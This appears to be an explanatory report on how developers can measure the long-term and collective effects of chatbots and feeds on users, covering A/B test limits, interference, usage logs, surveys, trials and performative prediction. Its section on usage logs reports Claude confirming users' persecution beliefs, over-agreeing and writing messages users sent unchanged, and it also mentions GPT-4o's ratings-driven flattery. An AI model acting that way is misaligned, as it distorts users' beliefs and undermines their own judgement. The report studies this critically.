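Reversals are most common for changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of the terms that push down low-quality posts. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the largest effect. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years they were less active overall than other users. Facebook found this only because it had a holdout, a group it treated differently from everyone else for a long time. Holdouts usually keep the old version of a product, but this one went without protections that other users had.

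Early results were also misleading in several other cases. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in a holdout group after three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first searched more because they needed more attempts to find what they wanted, but they gradually came back less often. Facebook found that sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the app at first but increased it after a year. In each case, people probably needed time to learn how good the product was.

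Flattery, like clickbait, can please users today while lowering quality, so it is among the changes for which short tests are least reliable. Facebook's users eventually became less active, which its business metrics could detect. But if people keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them, a holdout that measures only return visits would not detect a problem, however long it lasted.

#### Learning which early signs matter

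A company can combine several short-term metrics into a surrogate index, a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from early measurements. The right weights are hard to find. People who use an app heavily this week also tend to use it heavily next year, but partly because they have more free time, so a change that raises use this week won't necessarily raise it next year. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, researchers compared real long-term effects with estimates from ordinary user data, and the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign.

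Past experiments are a better source, but they can also show a false link between early and late effects. If a hundred tests each compared two identical versions, some treatment groups would by chance contain more enthusiastic users than their control groups, and these groups would be more active both in the first week and after a year. A plot of the results would show a strong link between early and late "effects", although no test had any effect at all. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and look for a link between the early result in one half and the late result in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they no longer create a false pattern.

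Even a well-estimated surrogate can fail once staff start to aim for it. For example, if activity on day 7 predicted activity on day 60 in past tests, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. But the reason for that increase may have nothing to do with why day-7 activity used to predict day-60 activity. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are very valuable for checking surrogates.

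Long experiments are difficult to run on chatbots because chatbots change quickly. A developer could keep 1 per cent of users on an old model for two years, but it would have to keep running that model and withhold every improvement from those users. If it updated everyone else five times in the meantime, the comparison would show the combined effect of the updates but not the effect of each one. The combined effect may be more useful for studying collective effects. For example, if a company launched 100 changes, each of which lowered the share of users who check important claims by 0.05 percentage points, a test with a million people in each group would normally miss the effect of each change, because the test's margin of error is about 0.14 points, but together the changes would lower the share by 5 points.

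Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out methods for estimating the total effect of many changes, and the outcomes in their examples are business metrics such as activity, retention and revenue. Their finding that reversals are rare may not hold for what users believe or how well they write without help. A change that increases activity after two weeks and after two years could still harm users' beliefs or their ability to write unaided.

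Some delayed effects arise from the connections between users rather than from anyone changing their mind. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a social network that suggests friends of friends as new contacts. At first the suggestions made the number of contacts per person more equal, but in the long run they could make it much less equal. New members also meet people through existing contacts, so each link the algorithm creates influences later links that it never suggested. The effects persisted after the simulated platform switched the suggestions off. The model is simplified and does not measure any real platform, but it shows how a network can remain altered after a rollback.

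### When one user's gain is another's loss

A larger or longer test won't remove the errors that arise from interference, when one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a developer gives 100 of them, chosen at random, a tool that writes better cover letters. Without the tool, each applicant would have had a 10 per cent chance of getting a job. If 20 of the 100 people with the tool are hired, the other 900 applicants share the remaining 80 jobs, and their chance falls to 8.9 per cent. The test shows a gain of about 11 percentage points. If the developer extrapolated this to all 1,000 applicants, it would expect about 111 more people to find work. But there would still be only 100 jobs, so giving everyone the tool would not increase the number of people hired.

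In this example, the tool makes an applicant 2.25 times as likely to be hired as someone without it. If that ratio stays the same as the tool spreads, the results are as follows.

| Applicants with the tool | Hired, with the tool | Hired, without it | Gap in an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 8.9% | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 15.0% | 6.7% | 8.3 points |
| 900 | 10.6% | 4.7% | 5.9 points |
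| 1,000 | 10.0% | none left | no comparison |

The test shows a benefit at every stage until everyone has the tool and there is no comparison group left. The chances of those without the tool fall by about half, so each of them has a growing reason to adopt it, even though applicants as a group gain nothing. In a real labour market the number of jobs isn't quite fixed. Better letters might help employers fill vacancies they would otherwise have left open, or worse matches might lead them to hire fewer people. The A/B test can't distinguish between these possibilities, since it measures only how applicants with the tool do relative to those without it.

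Interference can also hide a real effect. *A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features* (Saint-Jacques, Sorenson and colleagues, 2019), written at the professional network LinkedIn, gives the extreme hypothetical example of a feature that doubles the number of messages everyone sends as soon as one person has it. The treatment and control groups would both send twice as many messages, so the test would show no effect.

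Their remedy sorts messages into four classes, according to whether the sender and the recipient have the new feature. Suppose half of all users get it, and each class would have contained 1,000 messages without it. The feature leads its users to send 25 per cent more messages, and 40 per cent of the additional messages get a reply. Ignoring replies to replies, the classes then contain:

- 1,350 messages between people who both have the feature (250 additional messages and 100 replies);
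- 1,250 from people with it to people without it;
- 1,100 from people without it to people with it, including 100 replies;
- 1,000 between people who both lack it.

A standard A/B test compares the 2,600 messages from the treatment group with the 2,100 from the control group and shows a gain of 24 per cent. But if everyone had the feature, all four classes would behave like the first, and the total would be 5,400 messages instead of 4,000, a gain of 35 per cent. Saint-Jacques and colleagues estimate the full effect by comparing the first class with the last, each scaled up to the whole population. When they applied the method to real experiments at LinkedIn, they found the standard analysis underestimated the impact of new messaging features.

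The method works because LinkedIn knows who sent each message and who received it. A chatbot's developer may know that a user asked for a cover letter, but not which employer read it or who else applied. The method also assumes that messages between two people who don't have the feature stay the same, and the equivalent assumption would not hold for the job market in the table.

### Randomising groups, places or weeks

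Another remedy is cluster randomisation, which means randomising whole groups of people who affect one another. If the 1,000 applicants lived in ten separate towns, each with 100 applicants and 10 jobs, the developer could give the tool to everyone in five towns and no one in the other five. The hiring rate would be 10 per cent in both sets of towns, so the test would correctly show no gain.

This accuracy is expensive. People in the same cluster tend to resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information than a person chosen independently. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

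1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between members of the same cluster. With 10,000 people per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 101. A million people in each group would then give roughly as much information as 10,000 people in an ordinary test, and the margin for daily return would grow from about 0.14 points to 1.4.

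Clusters also have to be reasonably separate, and in social networks they seldom are. According to *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (Nandy, Basu and colleagues, 2019), a company can either ignore the many links between clusters and accept a biased result, or keep only the few nearly isolated clusters and be left with too little data. For messaging, LinkedIn couldn't define clusters in advance, because its members often use the site to contact people they don't yet know.

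Nandy and colleagues propose an alternative for platforms where people compete for attention. They choose a small group of authors and adjust what some readers see, so that each author in the group gets about as much exposure as they would if everyone had the new ranking. The rest of the network can stay mostly unchanged. The method only works if the platform affects authors through something it can calculate, such as the total feedback each one receives. A feed's operator can often meet this condition because it controls who sees which post, but a chatbot developer doesn't control who reads its users' essays or job applications.

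Randomising by region is simpler. The developer releases a new version to everyone in some cities or countries and compares them with places that don't have it. Most neighbours, classmates and local competitors then have the same version. But there are few regions, and they differ in many ways. A recession or an election in one region during the test could easily affect the results more than the model does. People also read the same websites and apply for remote jobs across borders, so some interference would remain.

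The developer could also switch all users back and forth between the old and new versions, choosing at random which one runs each week. This suits effects that fade quickly. A taxi company can test a new way of matching drivers with passengers because today's waiting times have little influence on next week's. Opinions, skills and habits last longer. Someone who stopped checking a chatbot's answers while using the new version in week one might not start again when the old version returns in week two, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute that effect to the old version.

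A general chatbot is especially difficult to test because people use it for almost everything, and each use connects them to different people. Job applicants compete within a region or a profession, pupils within a school, and investors across the world. Clusters that suit one of these uses would be wrong for the others. Many people in the control group could also get a similar feature from a rival's chatbot, which would make the two groups more alike.

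Experiments on one use at a time are more promising. Saint-Jacques and colleagues mention designs that give a feature to different proportions of people in different places. A developer could offer a job-application tool to 10 per cent of applicants in some cities, 40 per cent in others and 90 per cent in the rest. If the tool only moved jobs from one applicant to another, the hiring rate among applicants without it would fall as more applicants received it, as in the table, while the overall rate stayed at 10 per cent. To measure this, the developer would need to know who was hired, including among people who had never used its chatbot.

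## Measuring effects on people after release

Once everyone has a new model, the developer no longer has a control group, but it can observe far more people for far longer. It can search conversation logs for signs of trouble, ask users how they are, or pay some of them to stop using the system for a while. Logs cover the most people but are weak evidence about causes. Randomised trials are much stronger evidence, but the existing ones are small and short.

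### Usage logs

Developers use models to classify conversations, both to protect privacy and because there are too many for people to read. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, used a tool called Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and Claude had done. Clio then grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster without quoting anyone at length. The researchers could work from the summaries and the frequency of each rating instead of reading the conversations.

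When Anthropic shares such results with outside researchers, it withholds any cluster with too few conversations or users, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. This protects privacy but could hide an effect confined to a small group, such as speakers of a minority language.

Logs are a good source on what people use a chatbot for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The paper also uses an automated pipeline to classify 1.58 million messages from adults on consumer plans, a sample described in *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for about three quarters of use, and relationships and personal reflection for only 1.9 per cent. Non-work messages rose from about 53 per cent of the total in June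 2024 to 72 per cent a year later. An earlier Anthropic study classed about 131,000 of 4.5 million Claude conversations, or 3 per cent, as emotional or personal. A developer can use these figures to decide where to look for collective effects, but they don't show the effects themselves, such as whether people are becoming worse at writing cover letters.

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring effects. It covers three ways a conversation could "disempower" a user: distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgements with Claude's, or leading them to act against their own values. In one severe pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In another, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation, and appeared to send them almost unchanged.

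A severe risk of distorted beliefs occurred in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations a day. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 48 of every 100,000 conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 18 of every 100,000.

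The researchers think actual harm is probably more common than they measured, since someone who leaves a partner on Claude's advice and regrets it may never return to say so. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the ratings could also overstate harm. More than 95 per cent of them were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that labelled every moderate case as severe would still pass.

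The most common source of distorted beliefs was Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, often about another person's feelings or motives. In most of the clusters, the problem worsened as the conversation went on. A replay that stops after one reply, as OpenAI's did, would miss this.

#### Trends and user ratings

Moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to these models. The trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the mix of users who give feedback may have changed.

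People may also have begun to discuss different subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Suppose the rate is 8 per cent for relationships and 1 per cent for everything else. If relationships grow from 5 to 10 per cent of all conversations, the overall rate rises from 1.35 to 1.7 per cent, an increase of about a quarter, even though conversations on each subject are no riskier than before. A developer could check for this by comparing rates within each subject, but it would still have to separate changes in the model from changes in how people use it.

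Users also gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. A developer that trains on such ratings may therefore encourage disempowering replies, much as OpenAI's use of ratings seems to have encouraged flattery in GPT-4o. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. The users' ratings make a thumbs-up poor evidence that a conversation was good for someone. They don't prove that users misjudged their own interests, since some people may want to hand over a decision.

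### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent would be 1.2 million people, though some people belong to more than one group.

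These figures are uncertain because even a good classifier makes many mistakes when what it detects is rare. Suppose 700 in a million users are in crisis, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the measured rate is 0.16 per cent when the true rate is 0.07 per cent. If engineers halve the false alarms, the measured rate falls by almost a third, even though just as many users are in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. To follow a trend reliably, a company would need to run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a while.

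Even a perfect count would not show ChatGPT's effect on these people. Mental health crises occur in every population, and people in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night. The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning could include some who sought help after a good reply and others who got worse after a bad one.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65 per cent in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80 per cent in conversations involving emotional reliance. This is good evidence that OpenAI can change how its model responds to users in crisis. To find out how much the change helped them, the company would have to learn what happened to them afterwards.

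### Asking users how they are

Surveys can measure outcomes that people never mention to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compares Claude users' wellbeing with how they use AI. According to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with usage data. Participants rated their relationships, their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves.

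On Claude.ai, the amount of use had almost no relationship with any of these ratings, even among the heaviest users. The ratings were more closely related to how deliberately people used AI. Those who used it by choice rather than out of habit gave higher ratings on every measure, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for feeling capable and 0.17 for life satisfaction. These links are modest, accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation in self-knowledge ratings (0.36²) and about 3 per cent in life satisfaction ratings.

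Anthropic acknowledges that the study can't establish causation. Deliberate use might improve people's lives, or people whose lives are going well might find it easier to use AI deliberately. Some people may also describe everything about themselves favourably, which would make the answers correlate even if deliberate use and well-being were unrelated.

The lack of a relationship with time spent is also ambiguous. If unhappy people used Claude more, and using it made them happier, the two tendencies could cancel out. The same could happen if heavy use helped some people and harmed others.

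The follow-up survey found that people felt slightly less capable, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The fall was 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, and a quarter of them said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7 per cent of people aged 45 and over. This is worrying, but Anthropic found that increases in Claude use did not explain the decline, and many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable. Only 28 per cent of the original participants answered the second survey, so the result could also depend on who replied. A comparison group of young people who didn't use AI would help to separate these explanations.

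Anthropic also wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that the company could fairly easily have used measures psychologists had already validated. That would have made the results easier to compare with other research, such as a Harvard-led study that Faisal mentions. In that study, daily AI users were 30 per cent more likely to experience moderate depression, but this is also an association and could arise because depressed people turn to AI more often.

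People may not describe their own use accurately either. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports on research into Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. Only 12 per cent of the users surveyed said they used it mainly for companionship, but 51 per cent described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. In the chat logs, 93 per cent of users had at least one conversation that resembled companionship. A researcher who asked only about users' main reason for using the service would have greatly underestimated this kind of use.

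### Randomised trials

In a trial, researchers can assign people to use a chatbot in a particular way, or to stop using it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial that OpenAI and MIT Media Lab ran with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks, along with a study of ordinary ChatGPT use. The trial team registered its plans in advance and randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. It then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

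In the trial, personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, compared with conversations on topics participants chose. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but MIT Media Lab states that this is only a correlation. The team assigned how participants used ChatGPT, but participants largely decided how long to use it, and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show how they would have fared without it.

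Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this by asking 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 per cent used it mostly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked for new ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices.

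Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely relative to the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, a small change for one person. The participants who stopped also reported interacting in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and having more social support (by 0.10). Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in their emotional state, their broader wellbeing or the time they spent working.

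The participants' own accounts suggest a mechanism. When they described how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent of responses mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. An effect like this would be very hard to find in conversation logs, because a request for a recipe looks harmless and the logs don't show that the user would otherwise have phoned a parent.

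#### How strong the evidence is

The trial is better evidence of a causal effect than any of the surveys, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported figures, is roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3.

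The control group also had a higher dropout rate. About 26 per cent of its members did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the treatment group, whose members could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, their leaving alone could produce a small difference in loneliness between the groups. The researchers adjusted for the unequal dropout and got similar results, but such adjustments can only account for differences the researchers measured.

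Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have reported the benefits they thought the researchers expected. The control group's one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Everyone in the trial was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who rely on it heavily for work may not have joined.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, at 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered. This could be a lasting effect of the break or a result of continued lower use, since the treatment group still reported using AI less than the control group. But among people who shared their usage data, the difference in ChatGPT use was not statistically significant.

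Loneliness fell more among people who had used their ChatGPT accounts for longer, while daily time spent on AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. If so, a trial with new users or a two-week A/B test could underestimate the effect. But people chose when to adopt ChatGPT, and those who adopted it early may differ in other ways.

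### Why one person's break is not a society without AI

Because of interference, even a perfect version of this trial could not show the effect on a whole society. A simple model shows how far apart the two could be. Let Y be a person's loneliness, let D be 1 if that person gives up AI and 0 otherwise, and let S be the share of the people around them who give it up:

Y = a + bD + cS

In the trial, D changed while S stayed close to zero, so the trial estimated b, which was about −0.10, but not c. If everyone gave up AI, D and S would both go from 0 to 1, and loneliness would change by b + c. That change would be twice the trial's estimate if c were also −0.10, and zero if c were 0.10.

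Either sign is plausible. A person looking for company might find it more easily if their friends had also stopped using chatbots, which would make c negative. But someone who asks a colleague for help may get it because AI saves the colleague time. If the whole office gave up AI, everyone would have more questions and less time to answer them, so c could be positive.

A person who stops using AI is still exposed to other people's use of it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from the systems around them, such as an algorithm that ranks their news feed or decides how urgently a hospital should see them. A browser extension can remove most personal exposure but little ambient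 exposure.

A two-week break by 306 people is also too short and too small to make institutions adjust. If AI assistants disappeared for years, schools might set different homework, companies might hire more junior staff, and people might return to online forums for advice. Each of these changes would affect people's social lives.

### Cohorts and natural experiments

Parikh and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI as they study diet or pollution, by following large populations for long periods. They compare existing experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Usage logs include only users, which they compare to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

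One alternative is a cohort study, in which researchers follow the same people for years, including some who don't use AI, and record their AI use before the outcomes occur. Parikh and colleagues outline a study of 13- to 17-year-olds never diagnosed with depression. Researchers would track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs, and count how many developed depression. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

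If 5 per cent of non-users and 5.5 per cent of users became depressed within a year, such a study would need about 31,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, chatbots might not have caused the difference. Adolescents who are about to become depressed may seek out a chatbot before anyone diagnoses them, and a bias of half a percentage point would be enough to produce or hide a difference of this size.

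People who use AI differ from those who don't in many other ways. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73 per cent of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a degree. Education is also linked to health, so simply comparing users with non-users could make using AI look better for people's health than it is.

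Natural experiments can avoid some of these biases. They use a change that people didn't choose, such as a new law or a stricter safety filter, and compare the people it affected with others. Suppose one country bans companion chatbots for teenagers, and the share of its teenagers who report severe loneliness falls from 10 to 9 per cent over the next two years. In a similar country without a ban, the share rises from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between the two changes. The estimate is valid only if loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the ban. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the two countries' trends in earlier years.

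This design measures collective effects better than the deactivation trial does, because a ban changes the behaviour of a teenager's friends as well as the teenager's own. The result therefore includes much of c, the effect that people have on one another.

Suitable changes are hard to find. Parikh and colleagues note that one model update can reach millions of people wherever they live, which may leave no unaffected country for comparison. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, reached users everywhere at almost the same time. Researchers could compare the days before and after, but the update lasted less than a week and is unlikely to have measurably changed national figures on divorce or depression. Changes that only some countries adopt, or that a developer deliberately introduces at different times in different places, would be much more informative.

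Parikh and colleagues propose a research agenda and don't estimate AI's effect on any health outcome. The methods they propose are well established for other exposures, but they may take several years to give answers, and AI systems change every few months. As with a long holdout, results from a cohort study that began in 2024 might not apply to the latest chatbot.

### Attributing a change to one system

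Even if a cohort study showed that AI had made people lonelier, a developer would not know how much of the change its own model had caused. Many people use more than one chatbot, and rival developers often release similar features within months of each other. Loneliness also depends on housing, remote work and social media, which may change over the same period. The same problem arises in studies of how chatbots affect written and spoken language, since several models may use the same words unusually often.

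Some effects can't be divided between developers. Suppose three similar chatbots each have a third of the market, and people who use any of them ask their colleagues fewer questions. If one chatbot disappeared, its users would switch to the other two and still ask fewer questions. Each developer could therefore truthfully report that withdrawing its own chatbot would make no difference, even though the three together caused the entire change.

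A developer also can't see much of what it would need to measure. When someone stops using its chatbot, the logs don't show whether they moved to a rival, gave up AI or became too ill to use it. People who have never used the product don't appear at all, even if they lost a job to someone who had. Surveys of the general public can reach them. According to The Decoder, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic in late 2025. The survey covered people's hopes and fears about AI, which are different from AI's effects on them.

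Many of the outcomes also occur outside the chat. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions. In April it had launched a survey about people's work and expectations to help fill that gap. Survey answers can only partly replace exam results, employment records or medical diagnoses, which are held by schools, employers and health services. A developer could match those records to its logs only by learning much more about its users.

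## Feedback between a learning system and its users

An A/B test usually treats the new version as fixed while people respond to it. Many systems learn from those responses, so the system and its users can keep changing each other long after the test.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives a simple hypothetical example involving traffic forecasts. Drivers are leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road, and a navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster. If enough drivers take the country road, it fills up and the forecast turns out wrong.

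Suppose the country road takes 44 − 1.2f minutes when the app forecasts f minutes, because a lower forecast attracts more drivers. A forecast of 10 minutes leads to a drive of 32 minutes, while a forecast of 20 minutes is correct. But if the app starts at 10 and then always forecasts the last drive's time, its forecasts will be 10, 32, 5.6 and then 37.3 minutes, getting further from 20 each time.

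Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one forecast will come true even after publication, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Some forecasts also help make themselves true. For example, if a video service predicts that someone will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, that person is more likely to watch it.

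### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a general theory of machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that the developer will see after deploying that model, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

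PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning the data distribution is fixed, so training only has to fit it. Here θ affects both the predictions and the data used to judge them, which leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A stable point is a model that has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
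- An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, when each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce.

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows why stable and optimal predictions differ. To apply it to a video service, suppose 70 per cent of cooking fans would watch a cooking video if the service predicted 50 per cent. Each point added to the prediction raises the real figure by 0.2 points, because the service displays the video more prominently. For everyone else, the real figure starts at 30 per cent and changes at the same rate. The stable prediction for fans is 75 per cent, and 75 per cent of them then watch. The optimal prediction for fans is about 83 per cent, which is higher than the 77 per cent who then watch. But optimal predictions also make people's behaviour more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

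A model can reduce its loss by fitting people's current behaviour or by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. A firm's performative power is how far it can change its users' behaviour.

Developers can check for stability by retraining on the data they already have and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it depends on how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

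### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most that the distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
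- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter changes by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. It must be above zero.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time.

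For example, suppose a feed predicts that a user will watch θ minutes of cooking videos each day. The feed shows more of them when θ is higher, and the user watches 10 + eθ minutes on average. If the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is the number of minutes the user actually watches, then β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of e. The condition is therefore that e lies between −1 and 1. Each retraining sets θ to the average viewing time that the previous prediction produced.

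| Rounds of retraining | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 259.6 |

With e = 0.5, the predictions converge to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes. A user who would have watched for 10 minutes now watches for 20, so each day's data match the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. With e = 1.2, each minute added to the prediction adds 1.2 minutes of viewing, so the predictions grow without limit. A real user would eventually run out of time or interest, and e would fall.

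The traffic forecast fails for a similar reason, but there e is −1.2, so each correction overshoots. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest data. If the app averaged the last two drives instead of using only the latest, its forecasts would gradually settle at 20 minutes. The same averaging would not stop the runaway with e = 1.2.

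When people respond only weakly to a model, the stable and optimal points are also close together, under similar assumptions about the loss. Ordinary retraining is then nearly as good as possible, but only as measured by the developer's loss, which doesn't include whether the extra 10 minutes of cooking videos benefited the user.

### Assumptions that feeds and chatbots break

The basic theory assumes people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. But someone who has spent a year with a flattering chatbot may respond differently to an honest one than a new user would. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe "stateful" versions of the theory, in which the data also depend on what came before.

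The guarantee also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which the large neural networks behind feeds and chatbots generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the theory somewhat more realistic by having the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, since users respond to what a system shows them. But the developer still has to know how strongly users respond, and usually doesn't. Small changes in a model can also have abrupt effects. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches one half, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

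Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an election or a competitor's new product. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates these outside changes from the ones a model causes, but a developer sees only the combined result.

Accuracy after release is also not a reliable sign that a model is helping, as two of their hospital examples show. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient's death makes the model look accurate. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and staff prevent this with follow-up care, the model looks wrong. Retraining on that outcome could teach it that such patients don't need the care.

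### The sleep-reminder experiment

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests how much this kind of learning can matter. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of the platform, which had more than 400 million daily users. They spent an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. In the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded videos, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

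The platform ran the experiment from 29 April to 6 May 2022. It randomly assigned 10 per cent of users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., its feed-ranking algorithm added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for treated users. Each user's bonus ended once one reminder had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received that day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day.

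During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more at night and 2.18 per cent more overall than the control group. Only 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the bonus had no other effect, the whole difference in use came from people who received a reminder because of it. Luo and colleagues estimate that these people's night use rose by an amount equal to 93 per cent of the average night use among all users. They were already awake at night, so the rise was probably a smaller percentage of their own usual night use.

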